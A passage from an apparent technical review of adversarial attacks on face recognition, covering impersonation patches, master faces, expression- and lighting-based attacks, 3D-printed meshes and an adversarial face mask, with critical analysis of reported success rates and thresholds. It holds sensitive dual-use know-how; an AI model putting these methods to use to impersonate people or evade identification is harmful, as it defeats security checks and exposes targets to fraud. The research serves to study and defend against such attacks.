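Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SAP-DIFF*, did put generated patches on other people's faces. Their patch is a mask over part of the face, which they optimise in the latent space of Stable Diffusion. The search starts from a blend of the latent codes of the attacker's and the target's photographs. The objective has three parts:

- The attack loss brings the embedding of the masked face closer to the target's.
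- The directional loss moves the patch's latent code in the direction that leads from the attacker's face to the target's.
- The attention loss weakens the connection between the patch and the attacker's face inside the diffusion model, so that fewer of the attacker's own features end up in the patch.

When Wang and colleagues removed the attention loss, success on ArcFace fell from 98.0% to 81.8%. They tested this only on the original pairs, though the attention loss in particular might be expected to help a patch work on other faces.

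In the reuse test, patches made for randomly chosen targets were applied to 500 other face images from LFW. The table gives the impersonation rates.

| Model | Original pairs | Other face images |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.0% | 73.0% |
| CosFace | 93.2% | 85.6% |
| FaceNet | 95.0% | 99.2% |

This is evidence of transfer across images, but it is hard to say how general the result is. Wang and colleagues don't report how many patches or targets they used, or how many different people appear in the 500 images. The rates correspond to 365, 428 and 496 successes out of 500, which suggests 500 trials per model. If so, either one patch was applied to every face, or the faces were divided among several patches.

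On FaceNet, the success rate was higher on new faces than on the original pairs, although a patch would normally work best on the face it was made for. This also suggests that the selection of patches was small or favourable. The chosen patches were probably stronger than average, or their targets easier to impersonate.

There is no comparison with a mask that just shows the corresponding part of the target's face. Since the search starts from a blend that includes the target, the target's own features might account for some of the success. In the GenAP experiments, pasting on the target's eyes alone succeeded in up to 47% of cases.

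The patches worked on new faces but rarely transferred to other models. Patches made on FaceNet succeeded in 3.5% of cases on Face++, in 6% on a service from iFLYTEK and never on one from Aliyun. Optimising on three models together raised these rates to 75.5%, 19.5% and 5.5%. Park and colleagues had found a similar trade-off for universal perturbations in ordinary classifiers.

The attacker's access to the model is also unclear. Wang and colleagues say their attack needs only the model's output embeddings. But their algorithm takes the gradient of a loss that includes those embeddings, and they don't explain how to obtain this gradient from the outputs alone.

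A generated face can also be reused if it matches photographs of many people. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, searched StyleGAN's latent space for such "master faces". They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates, to maximise the number of stored photographs that match the generated face. Fewer than ten master faces matched over 40% of the people in LFW on each of three recognition systems. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) disputes how far such faces generalise.

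### Faces that share an attribute

A master face is not tied to any particular person. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) instead generate faces that match one chosen person but visibly differ from them, for example in gender. They explain why such faces exist through the geometry of the embedding space.

Embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. A k-dimensional subspace through the centre intersects this sphere in a lower-dimensional sphere, called a subsphere. On a globe, where d is 3, a plane through the centre (k = 2) intersects the surface in a great circle, such as the equator.

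Kim and colleagues conjecture that for an attribute such as gender or skin colour, there is a subsphere on which nearly every point is the embedding of a face with that attribute. This is stronger than claiming that such faces cluster together, because a subsphere that contains a point also contains the opposite point.

If the subsphere for female faces is known and the target is a man, the point on the subsphere nearest his embedding is the embedding of a female face. Dropping the part of his embedding that lies outside the subspace and scaling the rest back to length 1 gives this point.

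The distance between the two embeddings depends mainly on k and d. A random embedding has about √(k/d) of its length in the subspace, as with random noise and the data manifold. This is also the typical cosine between the embedding and its nearest point on the subsphere.

With d = 512, a common size, and k = 100, this is a cosine of 0.44, or an angle of about 64 degrees. The models that Kim and colleagues tested have cosine thresholds of 0.22 to 0.24 for accepting two LFW photographs as the same person. A typical target should therefore have a match on the subsphere, even though that match looks like a different kind of person.

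To find the subspheres, the team collected the embeddings of many faces with the same attribute and computed their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which they vary most. They combined these directions and used Arc2Face, the generator in FaceCloak, to generate faces from the results. These faces generally kept the attribute. The method worked less well for young children and people wearing hats, possibly because age and hats contribute little to a person's identity in the embedding.

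These pictures show what the generator produces from the embeddings, not necessarily which real faces have those embeddings. With another generator, almost all the faces looked like white men, whatever the attribute. The success rates give more systematic support. When the team had full access to the recognition model, 80.2% to 99.9% of the generated faces both matched the target and had the chosen attribute according to a separate classifier.

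The team also tested the faces on Amazon's commercial face comparison service. At the service's default confidence threshold of 0.8, eight success rates ranged from 66.6% to 93.9%, and the headline figure of over 93% is the best of these. On CelebA-HQ, the rates for five attributes were between 92.0% and 99.2%. With a threshold of 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, they fell to between 8.6% and 41.0%.

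These rates depend on information from the service itself, so they don't measure transfer from a surrogate. Faces made with only the team's own models matched in 22.2% to 62.8% of cases on CelebA-HQ at the default threshold. They almost never matched on FairFace, which has a much larger share of non-white faces. An ordinary pixel attack between two open models also succeeded in only 5.3% of cases on FairFace, compared with 87.6% on LFW. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models' embedding spaces differ more for kinds of faces that were rare in training.

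The geometry also suggests raising the match threshold as a defence. If two faces match when their cosine similarity is at least τ, the subsphere needs about dτ² dimensions before a typical target has a match on it, so doubling the threshold quadruples the number of dimensions required. Raising the threshold of an existing model would reject too many genuine users, but a prototype trained with a higher threshold reduced the attack's success by more than 80%.

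The attacker can compute the subsphere for an attribute once and reuse it for any target, but must generate a new face for each target because the face depends on the target's embedding. In the main tests, the team compared each generated face with the photograph of the target they had used to make it. They also report that faces made from selfies matched live video of the same people, but give no match rates.

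## Attacks built on a model of facial expression

The latent coordinates that GenAP searches have no fixed meaning. A single coordinate may change both the lighting and the jaw, and the attacker has little control over which features it changes. An attacker can instead use an explicit model of facial expression, with coordinates such as how far the corners of the mouth rise.

The main example is the Generalized Manifold Adversarial Attack (GMAA) of Li and colleagues, an impersonation attack. It computes the adversarial face against a set of photographs of the target with different expressions, called the state set, whereas earlier attacks used one photograph. It also produces a continuous family of adversarial faces, one for every expression, instead of a single image. A version called MAA produces the family of faces but attacks only one photograph of the target. Comparing the two versions,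 and adding the state set to older attacks, shows how much each change contributes.

### Describing an expression by its muscle movements

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System in 1978, building on work by the anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. It breaks expressions down into action units, which correspond to the contraction or relaxation of one or more muscles. Happiness combines raised cheeks (unit 6) with lip corners pulled up (unit 12). Surprise combines raised inner and outer brows (units 1 and 2), raised upper eyelids (unit 5) and a dropped jaw (unit 26). Trained coders also grade the intensity of each unit, from a trace to the maximum.

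A computer can represent an expression as a vector μ = (μ₁, …, μ_N), with one intensity per action unit. *GANimation* (Pumarola, Agudo and colleagues, 2018) reports that only about 30 units correspond to specific facial muscles, but that researchers have observed more than 7,000 combinations of units. Because the intensities vary continuously, a faint smile lies on the line between a neutral face and a broad smile.

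GANimation is a generator that takes a photograph and such a vector and redraws the face with the requested expression. It produces a colour image C and an attention mask A, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. In the notation of Li and colleagues, who borrow this design, the edited photograph is

A ⊙ C + (1 − A) ⊙ x.

Where A is 0, the original pixel stays, so hair, glasses and background can remain unchanged. Training doesn't require two photographs of the same person. The generator changes the expression and then changes it back, and one loss penalises any difference between the result and the original photograph. A second network estimates the action units in the edited picture, and another loss penalises differences from the requested ones.

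A good face recognition model should give nearly the same embedding to a smiling and a neutral image of the same person. That limits what an attacker can achieve by changing the expression alone.

### SemanticAdv and the limits of editing attributes

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) encountered this limit in *SemanticAdv*, the forerunner of GMAA. They used StarGAN, a generator that adds or removes attributes in a photograph, with 17 attributes, mostly expression and hair colour. The attacker edits one attribute, then looks for a picture between the original and the edited version that a recognition model accepts as a chosen other person.

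The simplest search varies a single number, the strength of the attribute. It fooled a ResNet-101 recognition model in 0.08% of cases. Qiu and colleagues then blended the two pictures inside the generator, using a feature map, which is a grid of intermediate values:

f* = β ⊙ f_original + (1 − β) ⊙ f_edited.

The second search blends the same original and edit as the first, but β now contains a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every entry of the feature map, so the blend can differ at every point. This raised the success rate to 100%. The fine pattern of weights fooled the model, and the attribute mainly determined where that pattern could go.

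Edits to expression were among the less effective. With a threshold that accepts about one in 10,000 pairs of different people as the same person, the attack succeeded less than half the time when it opened the mouth slightly or arched the eyebrows. The strict threshold reduced the success rate less when the attack added pale skin or eyeglasses. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to handle local changes of shape better than changes of colour.

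SemanticAdv's edited faces transferred to other models better than images made with CW, a standard pixel attack. Those made for ResNet-101 fooled three other models in 10.8% to 23.6% of cases, compared with 3.2% to 8.0% for CW. When both attacks had to meet a stricter threshold on the surrogate, the rates rose to 83.7% to 88.8% for SemanticAdv and 53.0% to 61.7% for CW. On the commercial service Face++, SemanticAdv reached 67.7% at best, while the strongest pixel attack reached 56.1%. Some of the comparisons with CW may overstate SemanticAdv's advantage, because when Qiu and colleagues count successes per photograph, SemanticAdv needs only one of its 17 edited versions to succeed, whereas CW has a single attempt.

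### How MAA and GMAA train their generator

SemanticAdv searches for a new blend for every pair of photographs. MAA and GMAA instead train a generator G that takes the attacker's photograph x and an action-unit vector μ and returns an adversarial face G(x, μ). The target is not an input, so each new target requires a new generator, but a trained generator can process a new photograph of any attacker in one pass.

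Training uses a random μ for each photograph and minimises the sum of four losses:

- The realism loss comes from a second network that learns to tell generated faces from real ones.
- The expression loss is the squared difference between μ and the action units that a predictor finds in G(x, μ).
- The editing loss compares G(x, μ) with the output of four ordinary expression editors built like GANimation. One edits the whole face and supplies its overall structure. The other three edit close-ups of the eyes, nose and mouth and supply fine detail.
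- The attack loss brings the embedding of the adversarial face closer to the target's.

For a single target photograph x* and K surrogate models with embeddings f₁, …, f_K, the attack loss is proportional to

(1/K) Σₖ [1 − cos(fₖ(x*), fₖ(T(G(x, μ))))],

where T sometimes resizes the face or adds noise, to help the attack transfer across models. Li and colleagues used three surrogates and tested on a fourth model.

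The same training would produce an ordinary expression editor without the attack loss, which trains the generator to make the edited face resemble the target in the surrogates' embeddings, whatever its expression. GenAP optimises its latent vector to fool the model, whereas a user of MAA can pick any action units μ, because the adversarial pattern comes from the trained weights of G.

Li and colleagues submitted happy, angry, sad, surprised and neutral versions of their adversarial faces to Face++ and to a service from Tencent. The expression had little effect on the confidence scores. The attack is trained to achieve this, but the result also suggests that the expression contributes little to fooling the services and mostly gives the visible changes a natural form. The attack has no perturbation budget, so only the realism and editing losses keep the result looking like the attacker.

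### One target photograph or several

GMAA averages the attack loss over the photographs in the state set. If the embeddings all have length 1, with a for the adversarial face and t₁, …, tₙ for the target's photographs, the average is

(1/n) Σᵢ (1 − a · tᵢ) = 1 − a · t̄,

where t̄ is the mean of the tᵢ. For each surrogate, attacking the whole state set is therefore the same as attacking the mean embedding, much as one version of OPOM moves photographs away from a mean. Averaging cancels part of what is peculiar to each picture.

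In the earlier example with reference embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), an attack on the first photograph alone scores adversarial faces at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) equally, because both have a cosine of 0.6 with that photograph's embedding. Their average cosines with the two references are 0.78 and 0.30 respectively, so an attack on the state set selects (0.6, 0.8), which matches both photographs.

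Li and colleagues tested the effect on pictures of one person from the Radboud Faces Database, a collection of posed studio portraits. They first computed attacks against one photograph and tested them on that photograph and three others. They then repeated the attacks with a state set of seven expressions (angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad and surprised), leaving out the photograph used for the test.

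They did the same with two older attacks. TIP-IM, which Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, computes a pixel perturbation for each photograph that moves its embedding towards the target's and away from the original. An extra loss term helps keep the result natural-looking. Li and colleagues gave it a budget of 12. AMT-GAN, from *Protecting Facial Privacy* (2022), puts the attack in make-up that a network transfers from a reference picture.

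The table gives success rates on Mobileface, in percent. Where there are two figures, the first is for the attack on one photograph and the second is for the attack on the state set. For MAA, the second figure is GMAA's success rate.

| Attack | Training photograph | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 86.33 | 58.03 → 70.93 | 34.42 → 49.20 | 22.21 → 42.43 |
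| AMT-GAN | 55.95 | 26.99 → 47.14 | 27.67 → 43.93 | 24.69 → 42.37 |
| MAA / GMAA | 72.62 | 43.44 → 67.50 | 33.08 → 41.24 | 29.56 → 47.21 |

Changing only the photograph of the target cuts TIP-IM's success rate from 86.33% to as little as 22.21%. Yang and colleagues had justified using substitutes for the stored photographs by arguing that all photographs of a person have similar embeddings. These results suggest that the embeddings are often not similar enough for an attack fitted to one photograph to work with another.

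The state set helps every attack on every photograph. The average gain is 16.0 percentage points for TIP-IM, 18.0 for AMT-GAN and 16.6 for MAA. TIP-IM, a pixel perturbation with no model of expression, thus benefits about as much as MAA, the expression-based attack. With the state set, TIP-IM beats GMAA on two of the three new photographs and averages 54.2% across all three, against 52.0% for GMAA.

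The family of expressions does little to help an attack computed from one photograph work on the others. On one of the two models tested, MAA's success rate on new photographs is on average 49% of its rate on the training photograph, compared with 47% for AMT-GAN and 44% for TIP-IM. On Facenet, the other model, the figures are 49% for MAA, 60% for AMT-GAN and 51% for TIP-IM.

GMAA has the highest average on Facenet, with 19.6% on the new photographs, compared with 15.8% for TIP-IM and 15.5% for AMT-GAN. But MAA already led there with a single target photograph, and the state set added a similar amount to all three attacks, between 5.9 and 7.1 points. The lead therefore seems to come from a stronger attack on this particular model. Li and colleagues don't report testing a generator trained in the same way but with a fixed expression, which would show whether varying the expression contributes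 to that strength.

With the state set, TIP-IM's rate on photograph 3 is 42.43% in this comparison but 39.4% in another table of the same paper, apparently for the same test. The lower figure would reduce TIP-IM's average to 53.2%, still above GMAA's, and wouldn't change which attack does better on any photograph.

The larger limitation is that all these rates are for one target in posed studio portraits. They cover many attackers' photographs, but the differences between photographs of the target are so large that another target could give quite different results. The test also doesn't cover changes in age, hair or everyday lighting. Li and colleagues give no rate on the training photograph after training on the state set, so it is unclear whether the attack becomes less successful on that photograph, as Lu and colleagues' universal attack did on its original photographs.

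### Larger state sets and generated expressions

Adding more photographs of each expression barely changed the success rate. Averaged over the three attacks and three test photographs, it was 49.9% on Mobileface with one photograph per expression, 50.1% with two and 49.7% with three. On Facenet it was 17.0%, 17.1% and 17.2%.

If the attack depends on the mean embedding, that would explain this result, because more portraits with the same seven expressions would hardly move the mean. But the experiment doesn't show that the variety of expressions matters, because Li and colleagues did not test seven photographs with the same expression, which might have worked just as well.

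In case an attacker has only one photograph of the target, Li and colleagues used their generator without the attack loss to produce the other expressions, much as FaceCloak generates pictures of its user. The table gives success rates, in percent, against a different photograph of the same target, first for the attack on one photograph and then for the attack on the generated state set.

| Attack | Facenet | Mobileface |
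|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 5.80 → 9.50 | 17.20 → 23.50 |
| AMT-GAN | 4.04 → 8.27 | 9.82 → 12.45 |
| MAA / GMAA | 6.60 → 10.60 | 13.50 → 21.60 |

Generated expressions helped in all six comparisons, by 2.6 to 8.1 points. Real expressions added more on Mobileface, but the two tests used different targets, so the gains aren't directly comparable. TIP-IM again did best on Mobileface and GMAA on Facenet. Even with the generated set, most attempts failed. An edited copy of a photograph also keeps the original's lighting, camera and make-up, so it can't help the attack work when they change.

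### Results on four recognition models

Li and colleagues also compared MAA with earlier attacks on four recognition models, each time using the other three as surrogates. They used one photograph of each of four targets for training and another for testing, so the rates reflect how well an attack carries over to a new photograph of the target as well as to a new model. The attackers' photographs come from CelebA-HQ and LFW, and all rates are in percent.

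| Photographs and attack | IRSE50 | IR152 | Facenet | Mobileface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, unaltered | 3.68 | 3.08 | 1.31 | 8.43 |
| CelebA-HQ, SemanticAdv | 26.53 | 10.24 | 7.80 | 55.32 |
| CelebA-HQ, TIP-IM | 44.20 | 16.09 | 14.46 | 65.36 |
| CelebA-HQ, AMT-GAN | 51.06 | 15.63 | 11.63 | 33.27 |
| CelebA-HQ, MAA | 60.40 | 29.43 | 18.91 | 56.13 |
| LFW, unaltered | 3.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 5.00 |
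| LFW, SemanticAdv | 33.60 | 10.40 | 8.80 | 37.40 |
| LFW, TIP-IM | 32.80 | 15.20 | 13.00 | 79.00 |
| LFW, AMT-GAN | 40.72 | 25.23 | 13.89 | 35.67 |
| LFW, MAA | 55.80 | 29.20 | 18.00 | 60.80 |

MAA does best on three of the four models for both photograph collections. On the fourth, Mobileface, TIP-IM beats it by 9.2 points on CelebA-HQ and 18.2 points on LFW. Mobileface is therefore an unfavourable model for judging MAA overall, though the state set added similar amounts to the three attacks on Facenet too.

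TIP-IM may work well against Mobileface partly because of the models' input sizes. Facenet takes images of 160 by 160 pixels, while Mobileface and the other two models take 112 by 112. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) report experiments with a momentum-based pixel attack, which suggest that fine perturbations transfer better between models that shrink a photograph to the same size. TIP-IM also uses momentum and changes individual pixels, so it may benefit in the same way, but they didn't test this for the attacks in the table.

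The thresholds are a further problem. Mobileface's rate of 8.43% for unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs is far above the intended 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that ten of the thirteen face-privacy methods they surveyed use the same four thresholds. These thresholds suit photographs cropped and aligned to the face, but many of the methods test on whole photographs. Models give pairs of different people higher similarity scores on whole photographs, because the photographs share things like framing and background. With these thresholds, the four models accepted 2.3% to 5.4% of such pairs, and Mobileface accepted the most.

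Correcting this can change the results a lot. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' reproduction of AMT-GAN's impersonation attack, using a threshold that matched the input lowered the success rate from 30.2% to 14.1%. They didn't survey GMAA, but its code builds on AMT-GAN's, so its rates may be inflated in the same way. All the attacks in a comparison share this advantage, so the gains from the state set are probably more reliable than the absolute rates, although the size of those gains could change too.

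### The continuity theorem

Li and colleagues also offer a proof that the adversarial faces made from one photograph form a continuous manifold on which every face is adversarial. Let G₀(μ) be the face generated from a fixed photograph, and P(x) the action units that the predictor finds in the face x. The proof measures the distance between two faces by

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖P(x₁) − P(x₂)‖.

It then assumes that the predictor recovers the requested expression exactly, so that P(G₀(μ)) = μ. This gives

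d(G₀(μ), G₀(ν)) = ‖μ − ν‖.

A small change in the action units therefore always produces an equally small change in the face, which is more than continuity requires.

But this follows from the choice of distance, which measures only differences in expression. Suppose a generator gave the face black hair whenever the intensity of a smile was below 0.5 and blond hair otherwise. The faces at 0.49 and 0.51 would have different hair colors, yet their distance would be only 0.02, and the generator would still count as continuous under the proof.

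The faces do change continuously in the ordinary sense, because the usual layers of a neural network are continuous functions. A small enough change in μ therefore changes the pixels, and the resulting embedding, only slightly. So if the adversarial face for one expression passes the threshold with some margin, the faces for all sufficiently similar expressions pass too. The attacker can't determine from either argument how similar the expressions have to be.

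The assumption that the predictor recovers μ exactly also fails in practice. Li and colleagues used OpenFace, a separate program that estimates action units, to compare the generated expressions with the requested ones. The mean squared error was 0.36, a typical error of about 0.6 per unit. That would be very large on GANimation's scale of 0 to 1 but moderate on OpenFace's scale of 0 to 5, and Li and colleagues don't specify which applies. Either way, two requests could produce the same measured expression, so the proof's one-to-one match between vectors and faces isn't guaranteed.

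The proof of the claim that every face on the manifold is adversarial assumes a well-trained generator. But MAA's success rates with randomly chosen expressions range from 18.0% to 60.8%, so many of the generated faces don't fool the tested model. The claim might be closer to the truth for the surrogate models, but Li and colleagues give no success rates for those.

An overall success rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across photographs and expressions. On Facenet, 18.91% of MAA's attempts with CelebA-HQ photographs succeed. If the expression made no difference, 18.91% of the attackers' photographs would work with every expression and the rest with none. If each expression had an independent 18.91% chance of working, an attacker who tried five would succeed with at least one for 65% of photographs, but all five would almost never work. The commercial scores hardly varied with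 expression, which suggests the first case, but they are averages over many photographs. A better test would measure the share of photographs for which every tested expression works.

### Later attacks that vary expression, light or pose

MAP, a more recent attack from *Machine Pareidolia* (Le and Woo, 2026), also disguises its edits as an emotion. It fine-tunes a diffusion model to change a face so that it looks surprised to people while recognition models match it to a chosen target. A CLIP-based loss guides the expression by aligning the change in the image with the difference between the phrases "a photo of face" and "a photo of surprised face". Le and Woo describe the edits in terms of action units, but the user doesn't supply an action-unit vector.

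The identity loss and the emotion loss can pull the model's weights in opposite directions. When the gradient g of one loss conflicts with the average direction e of the other, scaled to length 1, MAP removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g − min(0, g · e) e.

For example, if g = (1, −1) and e = (0, 1), then g · e = −1 and g′ = (1, 0). The update still reduces the first loss but no longer conflicts with the second. In a test on IR152 with one target, removing this step lowered the success rate from 80.3% to 71.2%.

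The same test gives the clearest evidence of what the change of expression contributes. Without that change, the success rate rose to 85.0%, but the pictures looked less realistic by a standard measure of image quality. Changing the expression therefore seems to make the attack harder to notice but slightly weaker. This agrees with the results for SemanticAdv and MAA, although the test covered only one target and one model.

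MAP impersonated its targets in 88.5% of cases on average across four models and two collections of photographs, compared with 77.9% for DiffAM, the best earlier make-up attack. Le and Woo call this a protection success rate, although it counts impersonations. The comparison needs some caution because Parlayıcı and colleagues couldn't reproduce DiffAM's published results. DiffAM's developers had reported success in 75.79% of cases, but the reproduction succeeded in 31.6% with the inherited thresholds and 14.7% with corrected ones. Le and Woo don't report how much MAP's success rate falls when only the photograph of the target changes.

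*Flux-Guard* (2026) combines impersonation with whatever edit the user describes in words. A single process makes both changes in the latent space of a diffusion model.

Li and colleagues proposed extending their approach from expression to lighting and pose. Others had already attacked through lighting. *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (2021), which appeared in a journal in 2024 according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), treats skin as a matte surface. The brightness of each point is then its own reflectance multiplied by a shading term s, which depends on the light L and on the direction N that the surface faces. Changing the light from L to L′ turns the image I into

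I′ = I · s(N, L′) / s(N, L).

The reflectance cancels out, so the attacker needs only the shape of the surface and the two lights. Gradient steps then adjust L′ instead of the pixels. This reduced the similarity to a reference photograph much more than random relighting did. Changing the lighting may therefore be a more effective attack than changing the expression, which on its own hardly fooled the models in SemanticAdv, though the two experiments measured different things.

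Work on pose has concentrated on patches. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) tests patches as the head tilts and turns and the light changes, separately and together. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes a generator that makes pose-invariant patches. The generator takes a picture of the target as input and, unlike GMAA's, does not need retraining for each new target.

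## Attacks fitted to the shape of the face

A pattern worn on the face has to work from more than one angle, and it bends around the nose and cheeks. Attackers can account for both with a three-dimensional model of the face. Some search the model for an adversarial face, while others use it only to predict how a pattern will look when someone wears it.

### Identity, expression and texture as coefficients

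Blanz and Vetter introduced the 3D morphable model in *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces* (1999). It describes a face as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles whose corners are called vertices. All the faces in such a model are in point-to-point correspondence, as Egger and colleagues (2019) explain in a survey of the field. The vertex at the tip of the nose on one face is therefore at the tip of the nose on every other, which makes it possible to average faces and measure how they vary:

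S = S̄ + B_id α + B_exp β and T = T̄ + B_tex τ.

S contains the positions of the vertices and T their colours, while S̄ and T̄ describe the average face. The columns of each matrix B are principal components of facial variation, and the coefficients α (identity), β (expression) and τ (texture) set how far to move along each one.

Identity and expression have separate coefficients because they come from different comparisons. *Recovering Facial Reflectance and Geometry from Multi-view Images* (2019) uses a model whose identity directions come from scans of people with neutral expressions, and whose expression directions come from the differences between expressive and neutral meshes of the same person. The separation is less reliable when a program estimates the coefficients from one photograph, since a naturally wide mouth can look like a slight smile. Unlike action units, the expression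 coefficients don't each correspond to particular muscles.

### Searching coefficients instead of vertices

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, use such a model for an impersonation attack called AT3D. The attacker wears a 3D-printed piece over part of the face. Let x_s be the attacker's photograph, x_t the target's and f the surrogate's embedding. AT3D looks for the coefficients that solve

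minimise −cos(f(x*), f(x_t)), where x* = M ⊙ R(α, β, τ) + (1 − M) ⊙ x_s.

R renders the chosen region of the 3D face using the attacker's head position and lighting. M is 1 where that region covers the photograph. The method computes gradients through the rendering step and updates α, β and τ in turn.

The alternative is to adjust every vertex directly. The piece for the eyes and nose has 18,368 triangles, which implies roughly 9,000 vertices and about 55,000 position and colour values, compared with 224 coefficients. Yang and colleagues argue that moving vertices separately breaks up the surface and leaves the search stuck in poor local optima, where no small change improves the result even though better solutions exist. Changing a coefficient moves all the vertices together, so the result still resembles a face.

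They tested both searches on 400 pairs of people from each of two photo collections. The table gives success rates on CelebA-HQ, averaged over three surrogates. The flat patch is a pixel pattern optimised over random image transformations.

| Region and search | Surrogate | Three unseen models | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, flat patch | 99.7% | 44.5% | 13.6% |
| Eyes, vertices | 66.5% | 37.7% | 27.3% |
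| Eyes, coefficients | 98.0% | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Eyes and nose, flat patch | 99.8% | 85.1% | 39.8% |
| Eyes and nose, vertices | 97.7% | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Eyes and nose, coefficients | 100% | 90.4% | 88.0% |
| Respirator, flat patch | 98.8% | 35.4% | 5.1% |
| Respirator, vertices | 52.5% | 23.4% | 28.5% |
| Respirator, coefficients | 91.1% | 38.9% | 45.5% |

On unseen models, searching coefficients instead of vertices gained about 28 percentage points for the eyes, 10 for the eyes and nose, and 16 for the respirator. On CosFace, however, the flat patch beat the coefficient search for the respirator region with all three surrogates.

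Yang and colleagues attribute the vertex search's weakness to both overfitting and local optima, but the results fit only local optima well. The flat patch shows signs of overfitting, but the vertex search often failed even on the surrogate, so it didn't find a good solution there either. The limit on changes may have contributed, because it had the same numerical value in both searches even though a unit of vertex position isn't comparable to a unit of a coefficient.

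The starting point mattered even more than the choice of search space. On LFW, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a piece over the eyes and nose, the coefficient search succeeded on the unseen models in 43.0% of cases when it started from the attacker's face and 79.7% when it started from the target's, compared with 62.3% for the vertex search. Both versions of the coefficient search fooled the surrogate on every pair. Starting from the target's coefficients puts the target's reconstructed features on the attacker before any optimisation. Yang and colleagues don't report how often that alone would succeed, though pasting on the target's eyes often did in the GenAP experiments.

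They also made printed pieces for 50 pairs of attacker and target. On three commercial services, average similarity scores rose from 8.5–24.1 to 74.9–84.2 out of 100. One phone matched 33 of the 50 attackers to their targets but accepted only 23 after its check for a live face. Three other devices accepted 16 of 30 attempts in total. Each piece was made for one attacker and one target, so these results are evidence that the attack still works in physical conditions, but they don't show whether other people could reuse a piece.

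### Simulating head pose and lighting

A 3D face model can also simulate how a patch looks as the head moves, so that the patch can be optimised for those changes. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* does this with Face3DAdv, which optimises the average impersonation loss over simulated views. In these views, the head tilts and turns by up to 15 degrees each way while the light moves from side to side. Face3DAdv uses difficult views more often, but this raised success by at most 2.3 points.

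The experiments combine two kinds of variation with a search over either pixels or the latent space of a face generator, as in GenAP. The table gives average success rates for eyeglass patches on CelebA-HQ when pose and lighting changed together.

| Search and variations | Surrogate | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, without 3D variations | 48.9% | 10.5% |
| Pixels, with 3D variations | 80.3% | 18.1% |
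| Generator, without 3D variations | 66.8% | 28.7% |
| Generator, with 3D variations | 82.9% | 36.2% |

Simulating the 3D variations helped most on the surrogate. On unseen models it added about 7.5 points to either search, while the generator added about 18 points with or without those variations. The simulation therefore seems to help the attack survive a change of view, and the generator a change of model.

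The same simulator produced the views for optimisation and testing, which favours Face3DAdv, but a physical test with five volunteers also supports the method. Against CosFace, Face3DAdv's eyeglasses succeeded in 64.6% of cases as the head tilted up and down, compared with 42.4% for GenAP's. When the lighting changed, the rates were 72.4% and 57.7%.

### One printed face mask for any wearer

AT3D and Face3DAdv make a separate object for each pair of people. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, looked for one pattern that anyone could wear on a fabric face mask to avoid recognition. They trained it on 500 photographs, five each of 50 men and 50 women, and fitted it to every photograph in four steps:

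1. A detector finds landmarks on the face, which determine where each part of the pattern belongs.
2. A neural network estimates the 3D position of the points on the face.
3. The method uses these positions to unfold the face and the pattern into the same flat map, much as an atlas flattens the globe.
4. It combines the two and folds the result back into the original view, so the pattern turns with the head and bends around the nose.

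Before combining them, the method shifts and rotates the pattern slightly, because people don't all wear a mask in the same position. It also varies the contrast and brightness and adds noise, to imitate changes in lighting and the camera. It doesn't turn the heads, so differences in pose come only from the training photographs.

Training minimises the average cosine similarity between each masked face and the same person's reference embedding, with a small penalty for abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. On 200 people who weren't in the training set, the pattern lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1. A pattern made for one wearer lowered it by only about 0.1 more. Personal fitting probably matters less here than for OPOM because the pattern covers half the face and has no perturbation budget.

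In the physical test, 15 men and 15 women walked along a corridor past one network camera. Each person made seven walks: one without a mask, four with ordinary or control masks, and two with the adversarial pattern, printed once on paper and once on fabric. The system counted a person as identified if it recognised them in at least seven of ten consecutive frames. It identified only one of the 30 people wearing the fabric version, which Zolfi and colleagues report as 3.34%. With every other kind of mask, including masks that showed the lower half of a stranger's face, it identified at least 25 people, or 83.34%.

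A result of one in 30 participants is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, but the difference from the other masks is far too large to be due to chance. The camera system ran the same recognition model that the team had used to compute the pattern. The pattern had a similar effect when they later analysed the recorded faces with other models. The test included new people, movement, printing and, in the later analysis, new models, but it used only one corridor and one camera.

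### A forehead pattern without a face model

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes GaP, a Gaussian patch made without a 3D model or gradients. The patch is a symmetric grey pattern of soft-edged ellipses on the forehead. At each step, the method tries 32 random ellipses and keeps the one that most reduces the similarity score from ArcFace. It places the patch at a fixed position on an aligned photograph.

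The team says the attack takes about 10,000 queries, although the run they plot used about 20,000. Their objective compares patched copies of two photographs with both originals, so each candidate needs four similarity scores. If they counted candidates instead of comparisons, the actual number of queries would be four times as high.

The table gives dodging success rates on LFW. FaceNet and SphereFace played no part in making the patch.

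| Forehead covering | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
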